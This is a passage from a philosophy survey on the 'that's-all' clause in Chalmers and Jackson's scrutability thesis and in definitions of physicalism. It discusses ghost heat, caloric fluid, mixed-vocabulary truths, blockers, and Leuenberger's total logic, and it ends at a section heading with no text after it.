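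Chalmers also tries to reduce the base to fewer kinds of truth. He suggests that we might derive the truths of microphysics from truths about experience and laws of nature, perhaps with the help of spatiotemporal and mathematical vocabulary. This smaller base still needs a that's-all clause to state that it leaves nothing out. In his glossary, he also adds that's-all truths to bases that contain only truths about experience, only truths about laws, or only truths about space and time.

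T is a sentence, and the derivations above work regardless of what makes it true. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that a special totality fact makes it true, but someone who rejects such facts can still follow every step.

### Knowing the conditional without knowing T

Two people could agree that "if PQTI, then there are no ghosts" is a priori and still disagree about ghosts. One might believe that ghosts exist but are neither physical nor part of anyone's experience. She can accept every line of the derivation and consistently reject T. The other might accept T and conclude that there are no ghosts. They disagree about whether T is true, which the derivation cannot settle.

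The conditional form of the scrutability thesis requires T to be true, because a base is a set of truths, but it doesn't require anyone to know T. If there were ghosts, the conditional would still be a priori, but PQTI would not truly describe our world. We would have to add the truths about ghosts to PQI and restate T for the larger base. This would not refute the general claim that all truths follow from a limited base, unless the world contained so many unrelated kinds of extra things that no small vocabulary could describe them.

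## Truths the clause may fail to settle

PQTI should settle not only the absence of ghosts but also ordinary truths, such as "heat is molecular motion". Ordinary truths can also depend on what does not exist, because a non-physical substance, if it existed, might fit the name "heat" as well as molecular motion does.

### Ghost heat and ghost water

In *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999), Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued that microphysics does not imply even routine scientific identities. One of their arguments, which Chalmers and Jackson discuss in their reply, concerns ghost heat, a hypothetical non-physical substance. Ghost heat would have the same effects as molecular motion, such as melting ice and warming hands, so each effect would have two sufficient causes.

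1. There is a scenario in which P is true and ghost heat exists alongside molecular motion.
2. In that scenario there are two kinds of heat, so "heat is molecular motion" is false.
3. Therefore P does not imply "heat is molecular motion".

The same argument works for ghost water, a non-physical liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like H2O. P may imply that H2O is *a* watery stuff (clear, drinkable, found in lakes and so on), but it does not imply that H2O is *the* watery stuff.

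Chalmers and Jackson are not certain of the two premises, that this kind of double causation is coherent and that we should describe the result as two kinds of heat. But they can accept the conclusion, because it concerns P alone. T excludes ghost heat just as it excludes angels, because if we removed the ghost heat, molecular motion would still melt the ice and P would still be true.

Block and Stalnaker anticipated this answer and objected that a "nothing but" condition is not part of microphysics, and that including it would make the truth of physics textbooks depend on the truth of physicalism. Chalmers and Jackson agree that P doesn't imply T, which is why they add T as a separate premise. This reply seems sufficient. Ghost heat shows that we need T even for truths about heat, but it gives no reason to think that T is false or too weak. But *Constructing the World. by David Chalmers*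 (2013), a review of Chalmers's book in the journal *Philosophy*, holds that his later discussion of ghost heat does not address the reviewer's objection.

In a later reply to Block, Jackson, in *Physicalism and the A Priori*, considers what we would say if we discovered two watery kinds. We might decide that there are two kinds of water, just as there turned out to be two kinds of jade. In that case "water is the watery stuff" would not be a priori. Jackson answers that people may use the word in different ways, and that his argument doesn't need uniqueness. For anyone who allows several kinds of water, the a priori sentence is "water is *a* watery stuff", and the derivation is:

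- H2O covers 70 percent of the Earth.
- H2O is the only watery stuff.
- Therefore water covers 70 percent of the Earth.

The word "only" now excludes any further water, as T does. If ghost water covered another tenth of the planet, the first premise would still be true, but water would cover 80 percent. The second premise follows from P and T together, but not from P alone.

Andreas Elpidorou raises a different objection in *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, which T does not help to answer. To derive truths about water from PQTI, a reasoner has to recognise water from a description of molecules. Elpidorou argues that people can fully possess the concept of water without this ability, even if they could recognise water from a description in everyday terms. Chalmers and Jackson can reply that they are concerned with ideal reasoners, but Elpidorou argues that any reasoner would need principles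 linking the microphysical level to the everyday one, and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot supply these principles without making their claim trivial. If he is right, PQTI fails to imply truths about water even if T excludes every rival to H2O.

### What simplicity can justify

Block and Stalnaker suggest we rule out ghost heat by appealing to simplicity. Chalmers and Jackson largely agree. Our observations fit both "P and T" and "P and there is ghost heat", and we choose the first by Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need. But simplicity is a reason to believe T, and the conditional "if PQTI, then heat is molecular motion" doesn't depend on our reasons for believing T.

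Block and Stalnaker also raise a doubt about the conditional itself. We can evaluate it from an armchair, but we may be relying on beliefs absorbed from science, such as the belief that the world is simple. If so, our knowledge of the conditional would depend on experience.

Chalmers and Jackson answer by considering X, a full description of a world that is not simple. We can still work out what the word "heat" would apply to if X were true. If our belief that the world is simple influences this judgement too, it cannot justify the judgement, since X implies that the belief is false. The belief may have influenced how we acquired the concept of heat, but that is different from justifying the judgement. If we instead use the belief only when we consider simple worlds, such as the one PQTI describes, then we must be able to tell from the description that the world is simple. In that case, we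 can derive the belief from PQTI and need not assume it.

The second half of this answer relies on PQTI implying that the world is simple in whatever way the derivation requires. deRosset doubts that it does, citing a substance that is a stronger rival to molecular motion than ghost heat is.

### Caloric fluid

Scientists usually identify the temperature of a fluid with its mean molecular kinetic energy (MMKE), the average energy of its molecules' motion. deRosset assumes we know a priori that temperature is whatever best plays the temperature role, which includes making thermometers rise and stoves feel hot.

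He then defines caloric fluid as a non-physical substance that typically carries the influence of MMKE to its effects, and that otherwise plays the temperature role better than MMKE does. Ghost heat plays that role only as well as MMKE. For example, capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, might cause caloric fluid to accumulate. The fluid would explain why hot sauce and muscle balm feel hot even when their molecules are not moving especially fast, which MMKE can't explain.

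1. We know a priori that temperature is whatever best plays the temperature role.
2. PQI leaves open whether there is caloric fluid.
3. If there is caloric fluid, temperature is not MMKE. So PQI does not imply "temperature is MMKE".
4. The derivation that excludes ghosts works only for positive sentences, since the entailment version of T concerns only positive truths.
5. "Temperature is not MMKE" and "there is caloric fluid" are not positive.
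6. So that derivation does not exclude either of them.

Line 5 follows from the word "best", which makes these sentences behave like "the tallest person is male". In a world without caloric fluid, temperature is MMKE. If we add enough of the fluid, MMKE becomes the second-best candidate, and temperature is no longer MMKE. If we then add an enormous region where molecular motion produces all the usual effects without the fluid, the fluid becomes a local anomaly and MMKE is the best candidate again. "Temperature is not MMKE" has then gone from true to false, and so has "there is caloric fluid". The substance still exists, but it no longer meets the definition because it doesn't play the role better than MMKE.

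The example threatens Chalmers's principle that all truths follow a priori from positive and anti-positive truths together. If line 1 is right, almost any sentence about temperature could be a counterexample.

Rejecting line 1 would be awkward for Chalmers and Jackson. They deny that most words have exact definitions, but they think it is plausibly a priori that heat, if it exists, is the *dominant* cause of our sensations of heat. They also suggest that "water" may apply to the dominant watery stuff around us, if there is one. "Dominant", like "best", involves a comparison with everything else of the relevant kind.

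#### Does PQTI describe a simple world?

Scientists can reject caloric fluid because they are entitled to assume that the causes of thermal effects have a simple structure. Chalmers argues in *Constructing the World* that PQTI plausibly describes a simple world, so it implies that the world is simple.

deRosset replies that we would also get a fairly simple world by adding "there is caloric fluid" to PQI and adjusting the that's-all clause to match. The reasoner needs a more specific premise, that the causal links between temperature and its effects are simple. But this premise is neither positive nor anti-positive. Adding caloric fluid to a simple world would make it false, and adding enough simple regions to a complicated world would make it true. It therefore raises the same problem as the sentence it was supposed to help us derive.

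Chalmers also holds that we can know all knowable truths about the everyday natural world from evidence about our own experiences and about the perceptible qualities of things. deRosset argues that this doesn't help either. If there were caloric fluid, it would typically cause our sensations of temperature, so we would perceive it. Evidence about perceptible qualities would then have to include the absence of caloric fluid, and we still wouldn't know how to derive that absence from PQTI.

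#### Would another version of T do better?

deRosset allows that a different version of T might succeed, though he notes that Chalmers discusses difficulties for the alternatives. The minimal-world version looks promising because it doesn't depend on which sentences are positive. It excludes caloric fluid if every PQI-world with the fluid outstrips a PQI-world without it.

This is less obvious than it was for ghost heat. When two causes are each sufficient, we can remove one and the other still produces the effect. But caloric fluid is a link in the chain between molecular motion and the thermometer, so in the smaller world molecular motion has to act on the thermometer directly. That smaller world is a duplicate of part of the larger one if duplicates have to match only in the intrinsic properties and arrangement of their parts, but not if they must also match in which parts act *directly*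 on which.

The first answer seems better, because acting directly means acting with nothing in between, and we should not expect duplicates to share that absence. If so, the minimal-world version excludes caloric fluid, and the objection applies only to the entailment version. Although the two versions exclude ghosts equally well, they may differ in how well they exclude a better candidate for temperature.

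#### Listing every rival

Someone who prefers the entailment version could look for a positive sentence that would be true if there were caloric fluid. "There is a non-physical substance" is too broad, because deRosset calls a substance non-physical if physics does not need a term for it, and by that standard mud is non-physical.

A more careful proposal is to list every conceivable substance that fits the definition of caloric fluid, as C1, C2 and so on. The claim "C1 exists, or C2 exists, or ..." is plausibly positive, so T would exclude everything on the list, just as it excludes ghosts. If "there is caloric fluid" implies that something on the list exists, T excludes caloric fluid too.

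For that last step, it must be a priori that the list is complete. Write K(s) for "s is a candidate for being caloric fluid", with □ again meaning "it is a priori that". Since the list contains every conceivable candidate, we may grant that each substance is such that, a priori, it is on the list if it is a candidate:

∀s □(K(s) → s = C1 ∨ s = C2 ∨ ...)

But the proposal needs something else, that it is a priori that every candidate is on the list:

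□ ∀s (K(s) → s = C1 ∨ s = C2 ∨ ...)

The only difference is the order of "every" and "a priori". The Barcan formula, named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, would let us move from the first order to the second, but it is not valid in general. The three-object world is a counterexample. It is a priori of a that it is identical to a, b or c, and the same goes for b and c. So everything in that world is such that, a priori, it is one of the three. But it is not a priori that everything is one of the three, because there is a scenario that also contains d. deRosset makes the same point using a list of all the concrete objects that actually exist.

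The Barcan-type step therefore has the same weakness as the original list of facts. It would still be safe in this case if "every substance" covered all conceivable substances, existing or not, and if the same substances were conceivable in every scenario. An S5-like principle offers some support for the second condition, since it implies that whatever is conceivable is a priori conceivable. But we would also have to make sense of a priori knowledge about particular substances that do not exist, and it isn't clear how a thinker could single one out. deRosset claims only that anyone who relies on the step needs to argue for it, not that it fails here.

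### Truths that mix vocabularies

Even if T excludes every ghost and every rival substance, a reasoner must still be able to derive all the truths about the things that do exist. Chalmers defends this wider claim by dividing the hard cases into families, such as mathematical, moral, modal and social truths, and arguing that the truths in each family are scrutable. Stephan Leuenberger (2019), in *Structural problems for reductionism*, argues that this strategy leaves out sentences that use words from more than one family.

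Some mixed sentences cause no trouble. If we can derive "grass is green" and "seven is prime" separately, we can also derive "grass is green and seven is prime". But "something is both black and square" does not consist of two complete sentences, so we can't derive it by joining two results.

Imagine one world that contains only a black square and a grey circle, and another that contains only a black circle and a grey square. The truths about colour are the same in both worlds, since one thing is black and the other is grey, and so are the truths about shape, since one thing is a square and the other is a circle. But "there is a black square" is true only in the first world, so the colour and shape truths together don't settle it. Leuenberger points out that Jackson used a problem of this form in 1977 against adverbialism, a theory of perceptual experience.

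Leuenberger shows that the truths in one vocabulary can settle the truths in another without settling the mixed truths that combine the two. Let a thing be F if it is black and its world contains at least one circle and at least one thing that is not a circle. In the world with the black square, the truths that use only F and logical words amount to "there are two things, and exactly one of them is F". This implies that exactly one of the two things is a circle, so the F-truths settle all the truths about circles. But they don't settle whether the F thing is the circle, because the same F-truths hold in the world with the black circle.

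Leuenberger admits that F is an artificial property but argues that we could use more natural ones if we made the sentences more complicated.

A that's-all clause does not distinguish the two worlds. Both contain exactly two things, and neither outstrips the other. If the base consists of the separate colour and shape truths, the minimal-world version of T is true in both worlds, so it doesn't settle whether there is a black square. The entailment version is false in both, because the base fails to imply a positive truth in each world, either "there is a black square" or "there is a black circle". So if PQI failed to imply some positive truth of this mixed kind, the entailment version of T would be false and we could not include it in a base of truths.

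Leuenberger criticizes the argument that everything is scrutable, but he does not claim that PQTI has such a gap. PQTI easily handles his simpler cases. In one, a world with a proton and an electron contains one heavy and one light particle, and one positive and one negative charge. So does a world with their antiparticles, but there the heavy particle has the negative charge. P distinguishes these worlds because it describes mass and charge in a single vocabulary.

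In another of his cases, two people look at surfaces of two different physical types, and one experiences green while the other experiences red. A second world is physically the same, but the experiences are swapped. An unseen third surface of the same type as the first is plausibly green in one world and red in the other. The physical truths and the experiential truths, taken separately, don't settle its colour. But Q also includes the laws that connect experiences with physical states, and those laws differ between the two worlds.

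#### Pain, nerves and a hot stove

It is harder to see how PQTI would settle two sentences that Leuenberger takes from the philosopher Karen Bennett. Ann touches a stove. Her C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally use in examples about pain, fire, she is in pain, and her hand jerks back. Suppose a description of the world settles what would have happened if any one of these three things had been absent. For instance, without the pain, the fibres would not have fired and her hand would not have moved.

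The description may still leave open what would have happened if the pain and the firing had come apart. Four hypotheses about the mind agree with the description but give different answers:

| Hypothesis | Cause of the movement | "With pain but no firing, her hand would have jerked back" | "With firing but no pain, her hand would have jerked back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdeterminist dualism | Pain and firing, each sufficient alone | True | True |
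| Interactionist dualism | Pain | True | False |
| Epiphenomenalist dualism | Firing | False | True |
| One form of physicalism | Pain, which consists in the firing of properly connected fibres | False | False |

PQTI includes some statements about how experience would vary with physical conditions, but none whose "if" part combines the two in this way. T does not obviously help either, because the three dualist hypotheses include the same objects and experiences and differ only about what causes what. Unless an extra causal connection counts as an addition to the world, T cannot settle which hypothesis is true.

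Chalmers could reply that such sentences have no definite truth value. He says something like this about "the number two is a set of sets", which he treats as one of a few isolated cases. Leuenberger thinks this is less plausible for the sentences about Ann, and that mixed sentences, such as "some minds are brains" and "all sentient organisms have rights", are far from isolated. If many of them had no truth value, Chalmers could keep the thesis that all truths are scrutable, but the thesis would be much less informative than it seemed.

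The lack of a clear counterexample among mixed sentences is also weak evidence that there are none. Such sentences are often complicated, and our verdicts on them may depend on which theory of the mind we already accept. Leuenberger compares this to the physicist Arthur Eddington's story of a fish expert who uses a net with wide holes and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

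#### Definitions and asymmetry

Definitions would close the gap. If we could define both "black" and "square" in the vocabulary of the base, we could replace them in any sentence, including one that contains both. Rudolf Carnap tried to define all terms this way in 1928. But Chalmers and Jackson abandoned definitions with good reason, because decades of work have not produced an accepted definition even of "knowledge". Leuenberger adds that replacing a word by its definition in *every* context requires strong assumptions about the language, and that Carnap was dissatisfied with his own defence of them.

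In the abstract of his talk *Scrutability and the Problem of Cross-Family Quantification*, Leuenberger mentions another possibility, that of assuming the fundamental structure of the world lacks certain symmetries. To see how this might work, suppose that one of the two objects has a mass of one kilogram and the other a mass of two. If we can derive "the one-kilogram object is black" and "the one-kilogram object is square", we can conclude that something is both black and square. This combines the two families without our first having to settle a sentence that mixes colour and shape. In a perfectly symmetrical world, the method would fail, because any description in the base vocabulary that fitted one object would also fit the other.

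P would include any such asymmetry, so a reasoner could rely on it without further evidence. But asymmetry would not help with the sentences about Ann, because they do not depend on which object is which. The method also needs T to guarantee that "the one-kilogram object" fits only one thing, just as the identifying descriptions in I need T.

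## Physicalism and the problem of blockers

Physicalists need something like T even to state their view, which is about what the physical facts make necessary, whether or not anyone can derive it. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers borrows the philosopher Saul Kripke's image of God creating the world. If a world could be physically identical to ours but differ in its conscious experiences, then God still had work to do after fixing the physical facts, which physicalists deny.

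On the simplest definition, physicalism is true if every physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in all respects. A physical duplicate is a possible world exactly like ours in every physical respect. Philosophers call this a supervenience definition, because one set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot vary unless the second does. The definition correctly makes physicalism incompatible with the possibility of zombies, hypothetical beings who are physically just like us but have no conscious experience.

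The definition gives the wrong result for angels. Physicalists deny that there are any angels, but most think physicalism is a contingent truth, so they can accept that there could have been some. A world with everything ours has, plus one angel who affects nothing, would be a physical duplicate of our world but not a duplicate in all respects. By the definition, the mere possibility of such a world would make physicalism false. Daniel Stoljar calls this the epiphenomenal ectoplasm problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* (2021).

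### Minimal physical duplicates

Jackson proposed a solution in the early 1990s and defended it in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). On his definition, physicalism is true if every *minimal* physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in all respects. A minimal physical duplicate is exactly like our world physically and contains, in Jackson's words, "nothing more by way of kinds and particulars than it must" to be so (quoted in Blumson and Tang, *A note on the definition of physicalism*, 2015).

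The world with the extra angel is no longer a problem for the definition. Nothing physical requires the angel, so that world is not a minimal physical duplicate of ours and the definition does not cover it. But if our own world contained an angel, every minimal physical duplicate would lack it and so would differ from our world, and physicalism would be false. Under this definition, physicalists can therefore say that angels are possible but not actual.

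The simple definition requires P to necessitate every truth about our world, while Jackson's requires only that P and T(P) together do so. Because physicalism is a claim about necessity, T(P) here compares our world with metaphysically possible worlds. We needed scenarios only for claims about what we can derive a priori.

Chalmers proposed a different definition in 1996, on which physicalism is true if every physical duplicate of our world has all our world's positive properties, meaning those that adding something to the world cannot remove. The world with the extra angel passes this test because it has everything ours has.

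### A case against Jackson's definition

*Blocking Definitions of Materialism* (Hawthorne 2002) considers three supervenience definitions of materialism, another name for physicalism, in light of blockers. A blocker is a more troublesome addition to the world than an angel who affects nothing. Blumson and Tang's example is a benevolent angel whose spell changes nothing physical but stops everyone from feeling pain. An ordinary anaesthetic is not a blocker, because it works by changing the body, and a world with extra anaesthetic is not a physical duplicate of ours.

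Stoljar presents the problem with a case along these lines:

1. A certain physical condition produces pain unless a non-physical blocker intervenes. Nobody could be in this condition, with no blocker present, and feel no pain.
2. Our world contains people in this condition and no blockers, so they are in pain.
3. Any minimal physical duplicate of our world contains people in the same condition. It contains no blockers, because nothing physical requires one.
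4. So these people are in pain too. If all other experiences work in the same way, every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in all respects.
5. By Jackson's definition, physicalism is therefore true of our world.
6. But there is a possible world that is physically exactly like ours and in which a blocker prevents all pain. So the physical facts do not necessitate pain.
7. **Physicalism requires the physical facts to necessitate pain.** So Jackson's definition gives the wrong result.

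Line 7 is the most disputed. In Kripke's image, once God had fixed the physical facts, he would only have to refrain from creating blockers, and it isn't obvious that refraining counts as further work.

Some philosophers doubt that blockers raise a new problem. In *Physicalism UnBlocked* (2020), Witmer argues that the problem is only an elaborate version of a familiar objection to supervenience definitions of physicalism. One such objection is that supervenience is too weak. If pain were over and above the physical, but connected to certain physical conditions by brute necessity, supervenience would hold and physicalism would arguably still be false. Blockers would then matter only because they make this connection conditional.

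### Whether pain becomes a negative matter

If blockers are possible, "someone is in pain" may be a negative sentence. It is true in our world but false in the world with the benevolent angel, which seems to be our world with something added. But the sentence is negative in the technical sense only if the angel's world outstrips ours, which requires the angel's world to contain a duplicate of our world as a proper part.

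The obvious candidate for a duplicate of our world is everything in the angel's world except the angel. This part matches our world physically, but the people in it feel no pain. Lewis's definition requires duplicates to match only in their most basic properties and relations. Suppose that pain is not basic, and that people have it because of their physical condition and the absence of blockers. Then the part is a duplicate of our world despite the missing pain, so the angel's world outstrips ours and "someone is in pain" is negative. Being in pain would depend on what else exists, as being childless does.

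Suppose that pain *is* one of the basic properties. Then the angel's world contains no duplicate of ours, so it doesn't show that the sentence is negative. But line 3 of the objection becomes doubtful if minimality means outstripping no other physical duplicate. The angel's world no longer outstrips ours, and it can't outstrip a world that lacks both pain and blockers, since such a world is impossible by line 1. A world without pain can therefore be minimal, and physicalism is false by Jackson's definition. This is the right result if pain is a basic property in addition to the physical ones.

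So when we measure minimality by outstripping, blockers threaten Jackson's definition only if pain is *not* basic, as physicalists believe anyway.

Stoljar suggests that Chalmers's definition may avoid the blockers problem, because a physical duplicate of our world without any pain lacks a positive property that our world has. But this assumes that being in pain is a positive property. If blockers make it a negative one, the angel's world may have all of our world's positive properties, and Chalmers's definition also counts physicalism as true.

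### Sufficient when nothing else is present

Leuenberger rejects line 7. *Ceteris Absentibus Physicalism* (2008) defends a weaker form of physicalism, named after the Latin for "other things being absent". It requires the physical facts to be sufficient for pain only when nothing else is present. On this view, physicalism is compatible with the possibility of blockers, just as it is with the possibility of idle angels.

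Other examples make this more plausible. Ghost heat would make "heat is molecular motion" false without changing anything physical, yet nobody concludes that heat is non-physical. The physical facts don't necessitate that a wombat is childless either, since it might have a ghostly baby, but its childlessness hardly threatens physicalism.

However, in these cases we can see why the absence matters. To be childless just is to have no offspring, and "heat is molecular motion" implies that nothing else is heat. Pain does not seem to consist even partly in the absence of angels. If it depends on their absence, a physicalist should be able to explain why, and it is hard to see how facts about nerves could explain this.

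Blumson and Tang argue that Leuenberger's view also has a technical problem. He ranks worlds by their fundamental facts to determine which are minimal. One world is less than or equal to another if all the fundamental facts of the first also hold in the second. He needs our world to rank below the angel's world, so that the angel's world isn't minimal. Our world does rank below it if facts about experience are not fundamental.

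Blumson and Tang then consider a world with inverted spectra, a physical duplicate of ours in which people experience red wherever we experience green, and vice versa. If facts about experience are not fundamental, this world has the same fundamental facts as ours, so each world is less than or equal to the other even though they are different. But the ranking is supposed to be a partial order, in which two different things are never each less than or equal to the other.

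Leuenberger assumes that different worlds always differ in their fundamental facts. This assumption would solve the problem, but it would also make facts about experience fundamental if the inverted world is possible. It would then be a fundamental fact of our world that people are in pain. That fact doesn't hold in the angel's world, so our world wouldn't rank below the angel's. Blumson and Tang conclude that some minimal physical duplicate would lack experiences that we have, so blockers would refute physicalism after all.

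Leuenberger can avoid this problem, because he doesn't need a partial order. Chalmers and Jackson require that outstripping not hold in reverse, and he could add a similar condition. One world would then rank strictly below another if all its fundamental facts held in the other but not the reverse. If facts about experience are not fundamental, our world ranks strictly below the angel's world, which has an additional fact about an angel. Our world and the inverted world tie, so neither prevents the other from being minimal. The possibility of inverted spectra would then refute physicalism, as it should, but the possibility of blockers would not. This repair makes his position consistent, but it doesn't explain why pain should depend on an absence.

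### Definitions that exclude blockers

Inverted spectra also reveal a fault in Jackson's wording. If zombies are impossible but inverted spectra are possible, physicalism should be false, because the physical facts would not determine which colour experiences we have.

But our world contains experiences of green that it need not contain, since experiences of red could have taken their place. The same is true of the experiences of red in the inverted world. Every physical duplicate of our world must include some experiences, because zombies are impossible, but it need not include the particular ones it has. So no physical duplicate is minimal. "Every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of it in all respects" is then trivially true, just as "every unicorn in this room is white" is true of a room without unicorns. Jackson's definition therefore counts physicalism as true.

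Blumson and Tang fix this by adding a condition: physicalism is true if *there is* a minimal physical duplicate of our world and every such duplicate is a duplicate of our world in all respects. They introduce the condition to deal with inverted spectra, but it also excludes blockers. Suppose a minimal physical duplicate contained all our pains. If blockers are possible, a world could be physically the same but have a blocker in place of some of those pains. The duplicate would then contain more than it must, so it wouldn't be minimal. Therefore, either there is no minimal physical duplicate or it lacks some of our pains, and in both cases physicalism is false.

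In this argument, a thing is unnecessary if something else could have replaced it. Outstripping is a different test, because replacing one thing with another doesn't make a world bigger. Neither the inverted world nor ours outstrips the other, so both can be minimal. The inverted world is then a minimal physical duplicate that differs from ours, so physicalism is false without the extra condition.

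The table compares the definitions by asking whether each possibility, if genuine, would refute physicalism.

| Possibility | Every physical duplicate | Every minimal duplicate, in Jackson's wording | Blumson and Tang's definition | Every minimal duplicate, using outstripping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zombies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idle angels | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inverted spectra | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
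| Blockers | Yes | No | Yes | Only if experience is basic |

Someone certain that blockers would refute physicalism has a reason to prefer Blumson and Tang's definition. But we don't need it to handle inverted spectra, since outstripping gives the right result for them and leaves the question of blockers open. Stoljar also thinks it is an open question how blockers should be treated.

### Zombies and nothing else

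The choice of definition affects the best-known argument against physicalism, the conceivability argument. In Chalmers's basic version, Q stands for a single truth about experience, such as "someone is conscious", instead of all of them:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

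Line 3 fails for some choices of Q. Let Q be "nobody has experiences of kind K", and suppose Q is true of our world. In a physical duplicate of our world that also contains an angel with such experiences, P is true and Q is false. Physicalists can accept that such a duplicate is possible.

Chalmers suggests either requiring Q to be a positive truth or adding T to P, so that the argument concerns a world where P is true, nothing else exists, and Q is false. The first solution is less secure if blockers are possible, because "someone is in pain" may then be negative. A physical duplicate without pain might simply contain a blocker, which Leuenberger's physicalism allows. With T added, the argument applies to his view, since he also holds that the physical facts are sufficient for pain when nothing else is present.

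Leuenberger must therefore challenge one of the other lines. In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers distinguishes two usual replies. Type-A materialists typically hold that Q follows a priori from P, so they reject line 1. Type-B materialists typically accept that Q doesn't follow a priori but hold that P necessitates Q anyway, so they reject line 2. As Blumson and Tang report it, Leuenberger's reply combines elements of both. He accepts that we can conceive of P without consciousness, but denies that we can conceive of P and T without consciousness. He argues that when we try to imagine zombies, we only imagine blockers.

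This is surprising as an account of what people imagine, since few people think of a blocker when they picture a zombie. Leuenberger could answer that their picture leaves open whether a blocker is present, and that it becomes incoherent once they stipulate that there is none. But the possibility of blockers would explain only why pain doesn't follow from P alone. To show that the picture becomes incoherent, he would still need a separate argument that pain follows from P and T.

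## The logic of "and that's it"

Chalmers and Jackson's work suggests stating physicalism as the claim that the physical facts, together with the words "and that's it", entail every truth. In *Total Logic*, Leuenberger points out that we can't evaluate this suggestion without knowing what these words mean and which inferences they allow. He treats them as an operator, which, like "not", turns one sentence into another. It turns a description A into the completed description "A, and that's it", written T(A) here.

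Leuenberger adds this operator to propositional logic, which combines whole sentences with "and", "or" and "not". A model consists of a set of worlds, a list of the basic sentences true in each, and a relation that specifies which worlds outstrip which. T(A) is true in a world w if A is true in w and false in every world that w outstrips. This definition follows Chalmers and Jackson's minimal-world version of the clause.

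So T(A) is true in exactly the minimal A-worlds. On the University of Glasgow's *Philosophy Research* website, the abstract of a talk by Leuenberger presents this kind of sentence as a conjunction. If ↓ means "in every world that this one outstrips", then:

T(A) ↔ A ∧ ↓¬A

The operator ↓ behaves like "necessarily", except that it concerns only smaller worlds. This lets us apply familiar results about necessity to "that's it".

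### A model with four worlds

Suppose that the only things that could exist are one apple and one banana. There are then four worlds: an empty one, one with only the apple, one with only the banana, and one with both. The world with both outstrips the other three, and each world with one fruit outstrips only the empty world. Let A be "there is an apple" and B be "there is a banana".

| Sentence | Worlds where it is true | Worlds where it is true "and that's it" |
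|---|---|---|
| A | apple, both | apple |
| A and B | both | both |
| A or B | apple, banana, both | apple, banana |
| not A | empty, banana | empty |
| A or not A | all four | empty |

"A and B" entails A, because A is true wherever "A and B" is. But T(A and B) does not entail T(A). In the world with both fruits, T(A and B) is true, but T(A) is false because that world outstrips the apple world, where A is also true. So "there is an apple and a banana, and that's it" does not entail "there is an apple, and that's it". By contrast, "necessarily, A and B" does entail "necessarily, A".

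T obeys a different rule, which Leuenberger calls inverse monotonicity. If A entails C, and both A and T(C) are true, then T(A) is true. This is because T(C) requires C to be false in every smaller world, and since A entails C, A must be false in those worlds too. So if a description accounts for everything, any true description that entails it does too.

This rule applies to physicalism. If T(P) and Q are both true, then T(PQ) is true. But T(PQ) can be true when T(P) is false, so Chalmers and Jackson had to restate the clause when they added experience to the base.

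"Or" also behaves unusually. If T(A or B) is true, then at least one of T(A) and T(B) is true, but not necessarily both. For instance, T(B) is false in the apple world. T(A) and T(B) together entail T(A or B), but one of them alone is not always enough. A completed description can still leave questions open, since T(A or B) doesn't settle which fruit exists.

### What the determination results show

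A determination result shows that the formulas we can prove from a set of axioms and rules are exactly the ones that are true in every world of every model in a certain class.

Stephan Krämer (2023) summarises Leuenberger's results in *Grounds and Truthmakers*, a collection that includes Krämer's essay "That's It! Hyperintensional Total Logic". Leuenberger's base system adds two axioms and the rule of inverse monotonicity to ordinary propositional logic. It matches the class of all models, with no restrictions on the outstripping relation.

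But outstripping is not just any relation. It is transitive, meaning that if one world outstrips a second and the second outstrips a third, the first outstrips the third. It is also asymmetric, meaning that no two worlds outstrip each other and no world outstrips itself. The base system is too weak for models with these features, because it doesn't let us prove formulas such as this one, which depends on transitivity:

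T(A) → T(A ∨ (T(B) ∧ ¬T(A ∨ B)))

Suppose T(A) is true in a world w, and let v be any world that w outstrips. A is false in v and, by transitivity, in every world that v outstrips. So if T(B) is true in v, then T(A or B) is true there too. Therefore A and the part of the formula after the first "or" are both false in v. Since this holds for every such v, the formula is true in w.

Leuenberger adds one axiom to the base system to cover transitive models. The resulting system also matches the narrower class of models that are both transitive and asymmetric, so requiring asymmetry makes no more formulas provable.

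We can see why by imagining a world that outstrips itself. T(A) could never be true there, because A would have to be both true and false in that world. T(A) also can't be true anywhere in an endless series of ever smaller worlds that agree on all the basic sentences. If A is true in one of these worlds, it is also true in the next one down, so none of them is a minimal A-world. No formula of Leuenberger's language distinguishes the self-outstripping world from the endless series, although only the series is possible if outstripping is asymmetric.

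### Descriptions with no minimal world

Every consistent description has a minimal world if there are only finitely many worlds. We can start from any world where the description is true and keep moving to a smaller one where it is still true. Since we never return to the same world, we must eventually stop at a minimal world. With infinitely many worlds, this process might never end, and the description might have no minimal world.

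A possible example is gunk, philosophers' term for matter in which every part has smaller parts. Let G be the sentence "gunk fills some region".

1. G is true in a world that contains one litre of gunk and nothing else.
2. Half of this gunk could have existed alone, and G would still have been true.
3. The world with a litre outstrips the world with half a litre, because half a litre has no part that duplicates the whole litre.
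4. We can repeat this for half a litre, a quarter of a litre, and so on. The same reasoning applies to any other world with gunk.
5. So no world is a minimal G-world, and T(G) is false in every world.

G is consistent, but "G, and that's it" is a contradiction, so everything follows from it.

One could object to line 2 by denying that every portion of gunk could exist alone. But Chalmers and Jackson's argument against angels also assumes that we can remove part of a world and keep the rest. Anyone who accepts this assumption for angels but not for gunk needs to explain the difference.

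Gunk causes this problem only if there is no smallest amount of it that would make the description true. "There is at least one litre of gunk" has minimal worlds, because removing any gunk from exactly one litre would make the sentence false, but "There is more than one litre of gunk" has none, because there is no smallest amount above a litre. A base as detailed as P would specify exactly how much gunk there is and how it is arranged, so P could have a minimal world even if all matter were gunk.

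Leuenberger considers some further axioms about small worlds but does not endorse them. One is that no world is minimal, which would exclude the empty world. Another is that every non-minimal world outstrips a world that itself outstrips another. A world with a single indivisible particle would violate this axiom, because it would outstrip only the empty world. If all possible matter were gunk, with every part divisible into further parts, there would be no such world.

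### Descriptions that are true in the same worlds

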